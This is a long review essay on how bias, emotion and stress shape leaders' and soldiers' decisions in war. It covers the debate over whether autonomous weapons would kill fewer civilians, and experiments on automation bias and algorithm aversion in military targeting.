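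Groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis described in 1972, is the best-known account of how a group can make decisions worse. Members of a close-knit group value agreement so highly that they stop examining the plan. Doubters keep quiet and take everyone else's silence for consent, so the group seems more certain than its members are. Janis's leading example was the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, thought the plan was bad and later reproached himself for having said so little in the meetings. During the Cuban missile crisis the next year, Kennedy sometimes stayed away from his advisers' discussions so that they would speak more freely. However, Janis chose his cases knowing how each had turned out, and conformity is easy to find in a group whose plan has failed. Later laboratory tests gave the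 theory only partial support.

Groups can also misjudge even when everyone speaks up, because averaging their members' estimates cancels scattered errors but not hawkish biases, which push estimates in the same direction. Suppose a planned offensive has an even chance of success, and five advisers put it at 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent. Their average is 50, which is right. If overconfidence adds 15 points to every estimate, the average rises to 65, and a hundred more advisers with the same bias would not bring it down.

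Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested whether group discussion reduces hawkish biases. In three large experiments, they compared individuals with groups, some in which members had an equal say and some with a hierarchy. The biases included reactive devaluation (discounting an offer because an adversary made it), gambling to avoid losses, and the intentionality bias (reading harmful acts as deliberate). Groups showed the biases as strongly as individuals did, and neither group structure reduced them significantly. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

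Wayne, one of the four researchers, told Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call?* (2022) that the work challenges the idea of groups as a "panacea" for poor decisions. Kertzer, applying the work to Ukraine, thought that Vladimir Putin might take greater military risks because the invasion had gone worse than expected, and that discussion with others was unlikely to stop him. The experiments make it doubtful that discussing a decision is enough to remove bias from it. They do not show that advisers are useless, because the participants all had the same scenario, whereas a good intelligence service can supply facts that the leader lacks.

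### What experiments on the public can show about leaders

Whether such findings apply to a cabinet depends on how much politicians and officials differ from everyone else. In a separate study, Kertzer collected experiments run on both ordinary people and political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and officers. Each experiment varied a detail of a situation for some participants and measured how much this affected their answers. After a correction for the number of tests, the effect on elites differed significantly from the effect on the public in 19 of 162 comparisons, or about 12 per cent.

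Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, rechecked the result. They dropped 23 comparisons that were placebos, non-political or otherwise unsuitable, and merged similar ones. The share that differed rose to 21 of 90, or 23 per cent. They were more troubled that only 28 of the effects on the public and 30 of those on elites were statistically significant. If neither group reacts to a change in the scenario, the two will look alike whether or not they think alike. Of the 30 significant effects on elites, 19 differed from the effect on the public. That figure probably exaggerates the gap, because selecting significant results from small elite samples favours effects inflated by chance.

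Their breakdown is more encouraging for research on hawkish biases. Before the correction for multiple tests, elites and the public differed in 5 of the 24 comparisons that tested well-established psychological biases, and in 27 of the other 66. Public samples are therefore a better guide to leaders' biases than to their politics. This is consistent with Friedman's finding that officials were about as overconfident as people recruited online.

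Kertzer also compared the foreign policy preferences of elites and the public, using American surveys from 1975 to 2018 that covered 5,741 foreign policy leaders and 20,479 other people. After he adjusted for demographic differences, the correlation between the two groups' answers in each survey ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Much of the difference between elites and the public therefore seems to come from demographics. Elites may also resemble the public in their partisan loyalty. The political scientist Curtis Bram ran five experiments on local politicians, state legislators and members of the public, and found that all three groups were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power.

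None of this research reproduces a leader's knowledge of a particular rival or the stakes of a real decision. Researchers also have not run group experiments on real cabinets during crises, so the claim that discussion leaves a cabinet's biases intact combines two fairly solid findings that nobody has tested together.

### Rulers who face few checks

If discussion does not remove a bias that everyone in the room shares, checks on a leader must work mainly through other people's power to refuse. A parliament can withhold money, a cabinet can resign, and a party can replace its leader after a defeat. In the personalist regimes that McDermott studied, nobody can safely do these things, because the ruler controls the army and appointments. Advisers also have reason to hide bad news, so the ruler's mistakes last longer. These regimes differ from others in degree, and Horowitz and Stam point out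 that even Stalin and Mao had to work with a party's central committee.

The way leaders gain power also affects how cautious they tend to be. After the Second World War, American voters elected Eisenhower president, but not Douglas MacArthur, a more aggressive general. In countries where people take power through coups, cautious people tend not to seek it.

Horowitz and Stam's data fit this account better than they fit the simple story about military service. When they let the effect of a leader's background vary with the type of regime, service without combat raised the yearly chance of initiating a dispute by about 15 percentage points in extreme autocracies, among leaders with no rebel past. In all other states it added about 1 point, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Combat experience added about 8 points in extreme autocracies and made no difference elsewhere. Horowitz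 and Stam end by contrasting George W. Bush with Kennedy, but these estimates suggest that such a comparison would be more informative for two dictators than for two elected presidents.

### Wars that need no psychology

Many scholars of international relations think that leaders matter little next to power and institutions. By Horowitz and Stam's own estimates, the odds of initiating a dispute were about 2.4 times as high for a state with 10 per cent of the world's material capabilities as for a state with 1 per cent, while military service without combat multiplied a leader's odds by about 1.5. This comparison somewhat overstates the importance of power, because most states have only a tiny share of the world's capabilities. Among those states, differences in capabilities hardly change the odds, so a leader's past can matter more.

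In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon set out the strongest rival explanation, which treats war as a failure of bargaining. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1 to each. The first would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. War is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the first state and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the second. Both states would therefore prefer any deal that gives the first between 0.5 and 0.7 of the territory, and rational leaders should find one unless something prevents it. For example, each side may hide its real strength to get better terms, or a rising state may be unable to promise that it won't demand more once it is stronger. Such wars can break out between calm and unbiased leaders, and replacing the leaders would not prevent them.

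Bias enters this model through each state's estimate of the chance of winning. If the first state believes that its chance is 0.75, it will accept no less than 0.65 of the territory. If the second believes that the first state's chance is only 0.5, it will give up no more than 0.6. No division satisfies both, so they fight. In general, a deal becomes impossible when the two sides' estimates of the same probability differ by more than the combined cost of war, here 0.2. Ordinary overconfidence on both sides can produce a difference that large, but so can secret information, even when neither side makes an error of judgement.

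## Emotion and stress, and whether a machine without them would do better

A leader's mood, which may change within an hour of bad news, can distort estimates of who would win a war. Frightened or furious soldiers make mistakes that calm ones would not. Some roboticists and lawyers conclude that a machine, which feels neither fear nor rage, would kill fewer of the wrong people.

### Fear, anger and risk

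Fear and anger are both common in a crisis, but fear makes people see more danger and anger makes them see less. Psychologists trace the difference to what causes each emotion. People feel afraid when they are unsure what will happen and doubt that they can control it, and angry when they know whom to blame and think they can do something about it. The feeling then affects their judgement of other dangers too.

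In the autumn of 2001, after the September 11 attacks, the psychologist Jennifer Lerner and her colleagues tested how fear and anger affect judgments of risk in a representative sample of 973 Americans. They randomly assigned participants to be prompted to feel either afraid or angry about the attacks, then asked them how likely various dangers were. The frightened participants gave higher estimates and planned more precautions than the angry ones. People who were already more fearful or more angry before the experiment showed the same pattern.

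In the earlier example of two states bargaining over territory, suppose that anger leads each leader to overrate their own side's chance of winning by 0.12. Their estimates then differ by 0.24. A deal is possible only if the estimates differ by no more than 0.2, so the two states fight. If fear instead leads each leader to underrate that chance by 0.12, they have a wider range of possible deals than two accurate leaders would.

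McDermott, who wrote the chapter on fear, anger and risk in Yarhi-Milo and Clinton's *Inside the Situation Room* (2026), applies the finding to nuclear crises with two colleagues in *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* (Post, Slovic and McDermott 2026). They imagine an adversary that attacks the United States to force a concession. A president who fears heavy losses will probably hold back, and an angry one will consider riskier replies. When military respondents were asked how they would feel after such an escalation, 89 per cent expected high levels of anger and only 29 per cent high levels of fear. At least 18 per cent must have expected both, and the theory gives no clear prediction for them. The respondents were also guessing at their feelings from a position of safety, and may not like to admit fear. If their guesses are roughly right, though, anger is the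 more likely emotion, and it makes escalation look safer than it is.

Nuclear deterrence may depend on emotion. Carrying out a nuclear threat is irrational if the other side will retaliate massively, so a purely calculating leader would never do it. But Pauly and McDermott argue that a human leader might do it anyway out of emotion or bias, so such threats can be dangerous even when leaders have full control of their weapons.

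Dislike also affects estimates of a rival's resolve. Chubb (2026), in *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?*, found that people with negative feelings towards China expected it to be more resolved in a crisis. Those feelings predicted their estimates about as strongly as their views of China's military and economic strength did. So hostility may make a rival look more determined even while anger makes fighting it look less dangerous.

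Fear makes people cautious only when holding back seems safe. A leader who expects an attack tomorrow may think striking first is the careful choice. Soldiers and police officers are often in this position, because the person in front of them may be about to shoot. In one experiment, police officers had to decide quickly whether to shoot suspects who were either armed or surrendering. Making the officers anxious almost doubled their error rate, to nearly 20 per cent. In another, active-duty infantry under high stress shot at more targets, friend or foe, which the researchers attributed to self-preservation. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), by the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, cites both studies among many others. Heller collected them to defend autonomous weapons, so the selection leans towards examples of human failure.

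### What stress does to attention

Acute stress narrows attention to whatever seems most urgent. A pilot who has just dodged a missile on the way to strike a warehouse may watch the missile launcher and miss a family crossing the yard. People under stress can also hold less in mind, and they fall back on familiar responses even when these no longer fit. Psychologists also describe "ballistic" decisions, which people make without checking the consequences afterwards.

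Stress also cuts short the search for alternatives. In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan gave 101 students decision problems on a computer and threatened some of them with electric shocks. The threatened students more often answered before looking at all the options, and they went through them less systematically. They had no time limit, so the threat alone produced the effect.

People make more mistakes when they have to process the same information in less time. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, McDermott uses Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, effortful thinking. A nuclear crisis calls for slow thinking, but short deadlines push leaders towards fast thinking, which gives feelings more weight than facts. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *Psychological Biases in the Era of Nuclear Weapons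 and AI*, she called the distinction good shorthand but doubted that the evidence divides so neatly.

In two studies, researchers put experienced US Army Rangers and Navy SEALs through simulated combat with little sleep, extreme weather, hard exercise and verbal abuse from superiors. They then tested the abilities soldiers need when deciding whether to fire, such as vigilance, logical reasoning and short-term memory. All of these abilities declined more than they do in people who are drunk or sedated. The studies cannot separate the effects of fear from those of exhaustion, but real combat also combines the two.

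Other experiments test one source of stress at a time. High anxiety cut the shooting accuracy of experienced infantry by 20 to 40 per cent. Forty-nine minutes of a mentally demanding task made soldiers 16 per cent more likely to shoot at a target by mistake. Among Norwegian cadets who had barely slept, 59 per cent were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. Heller gives no figure for rested cadets, so sleep loss may explain only part of that result.

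### Anger, loss and the treatment of civilians

The errors in these experiments were unintentional, but soldiers also harm civilians on purpose, and anger matters more in those cases. In 2006 a US Army mental health team surveyed more than 1,700 soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent admitted to hitting or kicking non-combatants or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to report mistreatment as those with low levels. Troops who had seen heavy combat also reported more violations, particularly if they had lost a member of their team.

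A survey like this can't establish that anger caused the abuse, because troops in the most violent districts had more to be angry about and also lost more friends and had more tense encounters with civilians who might be hiding insurgents. The laboratory findings make a causal link more plausible, since people who become angry in one situation tend to blame others who had nothing to do with it. The true rate of abuse was probably above 10 per cent, because some people will not confess even in a confidential survey.

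These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that veterans who saw more combat hold less hawkish views, because combat could easily make the same person warier of wars and rougher with civilians. The veterans were also answering questions about foreign policy after they had come home, while the troops in Iraq were describing their conduct during the war.

On 16 March 1968, an American infantry company that had recently lost men to mines and booby traps entered the village of My Lai in Vietnam and killed several hundred unarmed people, many of them women and children. The soldiers met almost no resistance, so fear of the people they were shooting explains little of the massacre.

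### Arkin's case for robots that feel nothing

The roboticist Ronald Arkin used the Iraq survey as a starting point for his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. He argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, which he considered a low bar, though he did not expect them to be perfect.

Arkin's main reason is that a robot need not protect itself. A soldier who waits to make sure that an approaching figure is armed may be killed first. A robot can be built without the fear of being killed, so it can hold its fire, move closer to check, or let the other side shoot first. It has no desire for revenge when a comrade dies. Arkin also thought that a robot need not share the human habit of discarding information that contradicts expectations, which he blamed for the USS Vincennes's destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot that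 worked alongside soldiers could record their conduct and report abuses, which might deter some abuse.

Arkin proposed a component called an ethical governor, which sits between the software that selects a shot and the weapon. It blocks any shot that would break its rules, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Two people must give special permission to change the permanent rules. Although the design was meant to do without emotion, another component imitates guilt, which restrains people. If an attack does more harm than predicted, the robot loses the use of some of its weapons.

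There is good evidence that frightened, exhausted and angry people shoot at the wrong targets more often and abuse more civilians. The claim that a robot would do better is conjecture. A robot's lack of fear helps only if the robot can tell a civilian from a fighter, which Arkin accepted was an unsolved problem when he wrote, and only if its owners want it to be patient. An army that sends a robot ahead of a convoy might program it to fire on any car that comes close, to protect the soldiers behind it. Nobody has published a comparison of a fielded autonomous weapon with soldiers facing the same decisions, so nobody knows which makes fewer wrongful attacks.

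### Mercy and refusal

Opponents of autonomous weapons point out that a machine without anger also lacks pity. Human Rights Watch has called compassion "a key safeguard against the killing of civilians". The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus argues that a person who may lawfully kill an enemy soldier can still decide not to, and that people must still have this freedom at the moment of firing.

The philosopher Duncan Purves and his colleagues argue that a human soldier can reject an immoral order, while a weapon that cannot make moral judgements has no grounds to. At My Lai, Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, told his crew to open fire if the soldiers attacked, and had the villagers flown out. A single refusal saves few people when most of the company obeys. But a ruler who wants a massacre has to find many people willing to carry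 it out, and some may refuse, warn the victims or talk to journalists. With enough obedient machines, the ruler would need far fewer people.

Renic and Schwarz's *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) warns against equating calm with restraint. An official who feels nothing about the people on a list of names has no urge to hurt them, but also no urge to stop the killing. Renic and Schwarz revive a concern of the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the philosopher Günther Anders, who feared that turning people into parts of a technical system would make killing dispassionate and therefore more frequent.

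Compassion, however, fades as the number of victims grows, an effect that Slovic calls psychic numbing. A president would be horrified to have to kill one innocent person by hand to obtain the launch codes, while the millions of equally innocent people whom the missiles would kill remain a statistic. People also feel more for their own side. Post and his colleagues asked participants to imagine a ground war with Iran that the United States expected to win. They could continue it, or end it quickly with a nuclear weapon and save American soldiers' lives. When the researchers presented a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians beside one that would kill two million, 37.4 per cent of participants changed their preference, and the share willing to use a nuclear weapon rose. Many of the more punitive people who chose the smaller bomb thought their choice virtuous because it would spare American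 troops, so their compassion led them towards killing 100,000 foreigners.

### Heller's criticism and the replies to it

Heller thinks critics of autonomous weapons compare the machine with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls their anger. The soldiers in the experiments are tired, scared and overloaded. Heller adds that armies have had little success in training these weaknesses away. Telling people to suppress their emotions while making decisions doesn't work and can make the emotions stronger.

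Heller also denies that the law requires compassion. Killing civilians on purpose is always unlawful, and so is killing enemies who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Otherwise, soldiers may kill enemy combatants at any time, and sparing one is a moral choice. Some opponents of autonomous weapons concede this, and Heller seems right. But this doesn't refute the moral argument, since people can value mercy that no treaty demands.

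Heller's objections to the moral argument are practical. Mercy of the kind his opponents describe requires seeing the victim, but a bomber crew at 25,000 feet sees nobody. Mercy also cannot prevent mistakes, which kill many civilians. CNA (2018), a research organisation that advises the US military, attributed about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. Pity could not have saved the girls, because the soldiers did not know whom they were looking at. Heller's case has a gap here, because hesitation might have saved them. An unsure soldier who waits another minute may see that the supposed rifle is a sickle, and needs no compassion to do so. Arkin would reply that a robot can wait longer than a soldier can.

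Heller is even more sceptical about sparing enemies. He discusses a story from Anzio in the Second World War that the philosopher Michael Walzer retells as an example of humanity. British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather in plain view and frightened him off instead of shooting him. Their sergeant complained that the man's friends would now learn where the British trenches were. Heller adds that the German might have gone on to murder prisoners. Nobody knows whether he did, so the story shows only that mercy can have harmful consequences.

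On refusal, he argues that engineers could program a weapon never to attack anyone it has classed as a civilian. Soldiers can disobey a criminal order, but he infers from the number of massacres around the world that they obey far more often. That comparison is uncertain because refusals often go unrecorded, while massacres leave bodies that can be counted. The rule would also protect civilians only as long as commanders wanted to keep it. Arkin's two-person lock would stop a rogue operator, but not a government that ordered both people to unlock it.

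Schwarz and Renic (2025) reply to Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*. They say that the critics he attacks never assumed that soldiers were good, only that the law was written for fallible human beings who understand what killing means. They also say that he repeats the mistake he complains of, because he rejects the ideal soldier but then compares real soldiers with an ideal machine. They call the belief that machines will behave better than soldiers "an article of faith". Some of his evidence for what machines can do comes from companies selling them. A claim of nearly 95 per cent certainty in spotting weapons, for example, comes from a promotional video for a product that finds concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls.

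Heller's critics are right that Heller's evidence covers only one side, since the experiments compare stressed people with calmer people and none includes a machine. Their prediction that autonomous weapons will make war more brutal also lacks a comparison between people and machines. They concede that better data and hardware will fix some of the faults they list in computer vision, so the case against these weapons can't rest on those faults alone. A fair trial would show soldiers and a weapon the same confusing scenes under the same orders, and count the civilians each shot and the attackers each missed. Even that trial wouldn't show who would refuse a criminal order, because people in an exercise know that nobody will die.

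### A mistaken shooting in Khowst

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, the former Ranger officer Ray Ramos (2026) describes his own part in a misidentification. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. The men had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet and had already taken casualties. Radio intercepts suggested the enemy was tracking them and closing in. His snipers reported movement, his machine-gun team confirmed it, and he gave the order to fire. The fire wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

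Almost everything on Heller's list of human weaknesses was present, including exhaustion, danger, time pressure and too much to follow at once. But nobody lacked compassion for the victims, who were their own comrades, and Ramos doesn't describe panic or rage. He trusted his men because every source agreed. The sources may not have been independent, since the radio intercepts may have influenced what the snipers and gunners thought they saw, as earlier reports did for the drone team in Kabul. A robot without fear might have made the same mistake given the same reports.

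Ramos wants machines to inform such decisions rather than make them. He thinks that software which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented the shooting. He accepts autonomous weapons in uncluttered places such as the open ocean, but wants a person to decide in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and he believes that a machine matching pixels to learned patterns cannot judge which.

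His account is good evidence that people with every advantage still shoot the wrong people. One night in Khowst cannot settle his claim that AI can never replace human judgement in such places, because that is a claim about what machines are. Ramos did do something no robot could have done when he told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his, though people may feel less of that responsibility when a machine shares the decision. His preferred arrangement also depends on the officer. In the twentieth hour of a fight, he would have had to believe one machine over the snipers, the machine-gunners and the intercepts.

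## Following or rejecting a machine's advice about a target

An officer using the kind of software Ramos wanted in Khowst can make two mistakes that psychologists have named. Automation bias is following a machine's advice, or relying on the absence of an alert, when one should not. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is at least as good as the alternative.

Lawyers and ethicists who write about military AI worry mostly about automation bias. The legal scholar Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that they often repeat, without evidence, the assumption that officers will uncritically approve the machine's proposals. Accidents and experiments now provide some evidence, but it is mixed.

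### Bad advice, missing warnings and good advice ignored

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two kinds of error that automation bias produces. An error of commission is acting on a machine's wrong advice. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. Staff make an error of commission if they bomb a warehouse that software has marked as a rocket store when it holds only grain. Even if the warehouse does hold rockets, the crew make an error of omission if they stop watching the drone footage because software scans it for people, and then release the bomb when the software misses a family walking into the yard. An error of omission is probably harder to investigate, because nobody can point to a bad recommendation.

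A 2016 car crash, the first fatal American accident involving Tesla's driver-assistance software, shows how an omission happens. The software did not distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky, and the driver did not stop the car either. He was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

The best-known military errors of commission occurred during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified both aircraft as enemy missiles. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) blame failures in the automated tracking and in the system for telling friendly aircraft from threats, as well as the Army's established practice of favouring the automated settings. A crew that normally lets the system run automatically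 is poorly placed to notice when it makes a mistake.

Fifteen years earlier, a US Navy crew had made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a nearby airport. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the reading. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had recorded the plane climbing while men in the control room reported that it was descending towards them. The ship fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

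Kahn and her co-authors treat the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion. The term fits the outcome, but it is doubtful that the crew rejected the reading because it came from a machine. They expected an attack, and they might also have disbelieved a human lookout who reported a climbing airliner. British and Norwegian officers misread the German ships in 1940, when no computer was involved.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita attribute part of the contrast to differences between the two services. They describe the Army's approach to the Patriot as a bias towards the system and the Navy's approach to Aegis as a bias towards the human. Both services used automated systems for air defence, but their procedures, training and certification differed. Crews may override a correct reading if they learned from the Patriot accidents to question the software, or follow a wrong one if they learned from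 the Vincennes to trust it.

Two accidents cannot show whether crews more often follow wrong advice or reject correct advice. Investigators study the cases that ended in deaths, so their reports leave out the times a crew was right to follow a system or to ignore it. Experimenters know which advice was wrong, so they can count how often people rightly or wrongly follow it and how often they rightly or wrongly reject it.

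### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz, who had earlier studied leaders' military service with Stam, ran one of the largest such experiments with Lauren Kahn. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail.

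After five practice rounds with immediate feedback, participants judged ten more aircraft. They had ten or seven seconds for each, and one of the features was partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. In the other rounds they received no advice. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

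Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI by combining what they knew about it, how much they had heard about it and whether they had used it. They expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who know a little to overrate it, and people who know a lot to understand when to doubt it. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in other subjects, where beginners quickly become more confident than their knowledge justifies.

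The estimated chance that participants would change an answer after advice from the algorithm was about 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a middling background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

This curve shows only how often people changed their answers, though it is often cited as a measure of automation bias. It counts people whom good advice saved from a mistake together with people whom bad advice misled. Many participants also had little reason to defend their first answer. In the practice rounds, with two possible answers and no time limit, they were right only 53 per cent of the time. The right-hand end of the curve is uncertain too, because three-quarters of the answers came from people who scored below about 0.31 on an index whose highest scores approached 0.9.

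A smaller result gives better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. Horowitz and Kahn looked at participants who had done badly during practice, and counted how many of their changes of answer corrected a mistake and how many introduced one. About half of the changes were corrections among participants with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those with a lot.

Participants with below-average trust in AI paid little attention to whether the algorithm had been extensively tested, while more trusting participants changed their answers noticeably more often when it had. An army that publishes good test results may therefore persuade only people who already trust AI.

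### When a robot disagrees at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much heavier reliance on a machine's advice. Its 135 participants played drone operators and were reminded that mistakes could kill children. They saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a humanoid robot gave its opinion. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

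The robot told participants that it could make mistakes, but not that its opinions were random. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases, and when it agreed, they almost never did. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but after the robot disagreed, their final answers were right only 53.8 per cent, barely better than guessing. In a second experiment, 423 people online reversed their identification in 67.3 per cent of cases when the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent.

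Part of the gap between these reversal rates and Horowitz and Kahn's comes from how they were calculated. Holbrook's rates cover only the cases in which the machine disagreed. Horowitz and Kahn divided by every round with advice, including those in which the adviser agreed and participants had no reason to change. Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of those rounds. Random advice on a question with two answers disagrees about half the time, so if people changed only after disagreement, they gave way in about 46 per cent of such cases. The remaining gap of some 12 to 21 percentage points is still large, but both studies suggest that members of the public often yield when a machine contradicts them on a hard visual task.

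### Cadets and civilians on the same task

Kahn and Horowitz worked with Samotin, a researcher at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to repeat their experiment. In May 2025, 236 cadets identified the same kinds of aircraft. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To study errors rather than changes of mind, the researchers kept only the algorithm's advice and the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the aircraft against the guide.

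Civilians followed wrong advice in 143 of 1,592 trials (9.0 per cent) and cadets in 20 of 516 (3.9 per cent). These totals include trials in which the advice was right, so the percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. A regression using only the 870 usable trials with wrong advice estimated the chance of following it at 18.2 per cent for civilians and 8.3 per cent for cadets.

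Kahn and colleagues' study is good evidence that cadets are harder to mislead, but weak evidence of how often they needlessly reject good advice. As their measure of algorithm aversion, the researchers report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that people discount good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. But if about half of the cadets' 516 trials had correct advice, the researchers classed 229 of about 258 as rejections, nearly nine in ten. Cadets had identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly during practice, so many of these "rejections" were probably cases in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own first answer.

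It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that their military training and lessons on AI explain it. Cadets did know more about AI, but the regression controlled for each person's AI background, trust in AI, practice score, age and sex, and none of these predicted who would follow wrong advice. General knowledge of AI, at least as the survey measured it, therefore does not seem to explain the cadets' better results. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets answered in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, the civilians came from nine countries, and the cadets earned a small course bonus for taking part.

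The cadets do seem to have shown good judgement in one respect. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing, and they treated algorithms and human analysts alike. The comparable civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

### Officers who trusted their own eyes

Two experiments with military participants found no sign of automation bias. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, the smaller study, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each played a gunner with a remote-controlled weapon, covering colleagues on reconnaissance in an area where civilians also carried arms. The trainees watched twelve video clips of about 20 seconds, each showing a stranger approaching,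 and could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

Some clips carried labels like those of object-recognition software, which draws a box round an item and names it. Some of the labels did not match the rifle or camera in the person's hands. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a detectable effect on decisions to shoot. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees were confident enough in what they saw to ignore the labels. With 81 people making twelve decisions each, the study could have missed a modest effect, but it should have detected a tendency as strong as the one Holbrook found.

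The larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Shereshevsky, the political scientist Michael Gross and the security researcher Ryan Shandler, comes closest to real targeting. It recreated the interface and functions of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The main question was whether they would defer more to intelligence from an AI system than to intelligence from human analysts (University of Haifa, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*). The abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* by the security expert Schneier (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Participants approved more strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software.

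The researchers also tested "explainable AI", features that show a user the basis for a recommendation, and found that they reduced the aversion. Shereshevsky goes further, writing that more detailed information "eliminated the gap" between the two sources, though he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The result is evidence against the claim that officers trust machines more than people, but it does not show that they examine machine proposals carefully. Officers who approve most of their colleagues' proposals and slightly fewer of the software's may be averse to algorithms and still approve many bad strikes. Doubting a system that gives no reasons may also be a sensible habit, even if the experiment gave participants no particular cause for doubt.

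### Why the experiments disagree

Whether people could check the answer themselves explains much of the disagreement between the studies. Holbrook's participants had to recall a symbol they had seen for less than a second. Those who reversed their answers after the robot disagreed had been 49 per cent confident on average, against an average of 66 per cent for those who kept theirs. The Australian trainees, by contrast, could look at the stranger's hands. Horowitz and Kahn found the same tendency within one study. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after the algorithm's advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

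Deferring to a machine when unsure is sometimes the better choice. Someone who is right 72 per cent of the time and cannot tell which of their answers are wrong should always follow a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time. Their error rate will fall from 28 to 10 per cent, although every remaining error will be an error of commission, made by following wrong advice. Holbrook's robot was no more accurate than chance, so deferring to it did harm. The participants had no way of finding out how accurate it was.

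Holbrook and colleagues never told participants whether they or the robot had been right, and afterwards those in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Real targeting often lacks prompt feedback too, since an air force may not learn for weeks who was in a car or a building. After the Kabul strike, the people watching the footage took a fireball as proof that they had been right. Feedback can also make people trust a system too little. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more distrustful of a usually reliable system after seeing it fail once.

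High stakes make people more cautious about a machine's advice, but only partly protect them from following bad advice. The Israeli participants were most reluctant to rely on the software when more civilians would die. Holbrook's participants were less willing to reverse an answer when they had first identified the people as civilians. Still, most of them deferred to a robot that gave random advice in a game about killing children, perhaps because caring about the outcome made them want help with a task they found hard.

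Training probably matters too, but four of the five experiments tested either people with military training or members of the public, not both. Any difference between the Australian trainees and Holbrook's volunteers could therefore be due to the tasks. Only the West Point study compares future officers with civilians on the same task. Its results suggest that future officers make roughly half as many errors of commission, because of either their military education or the kind of person who seeks it.

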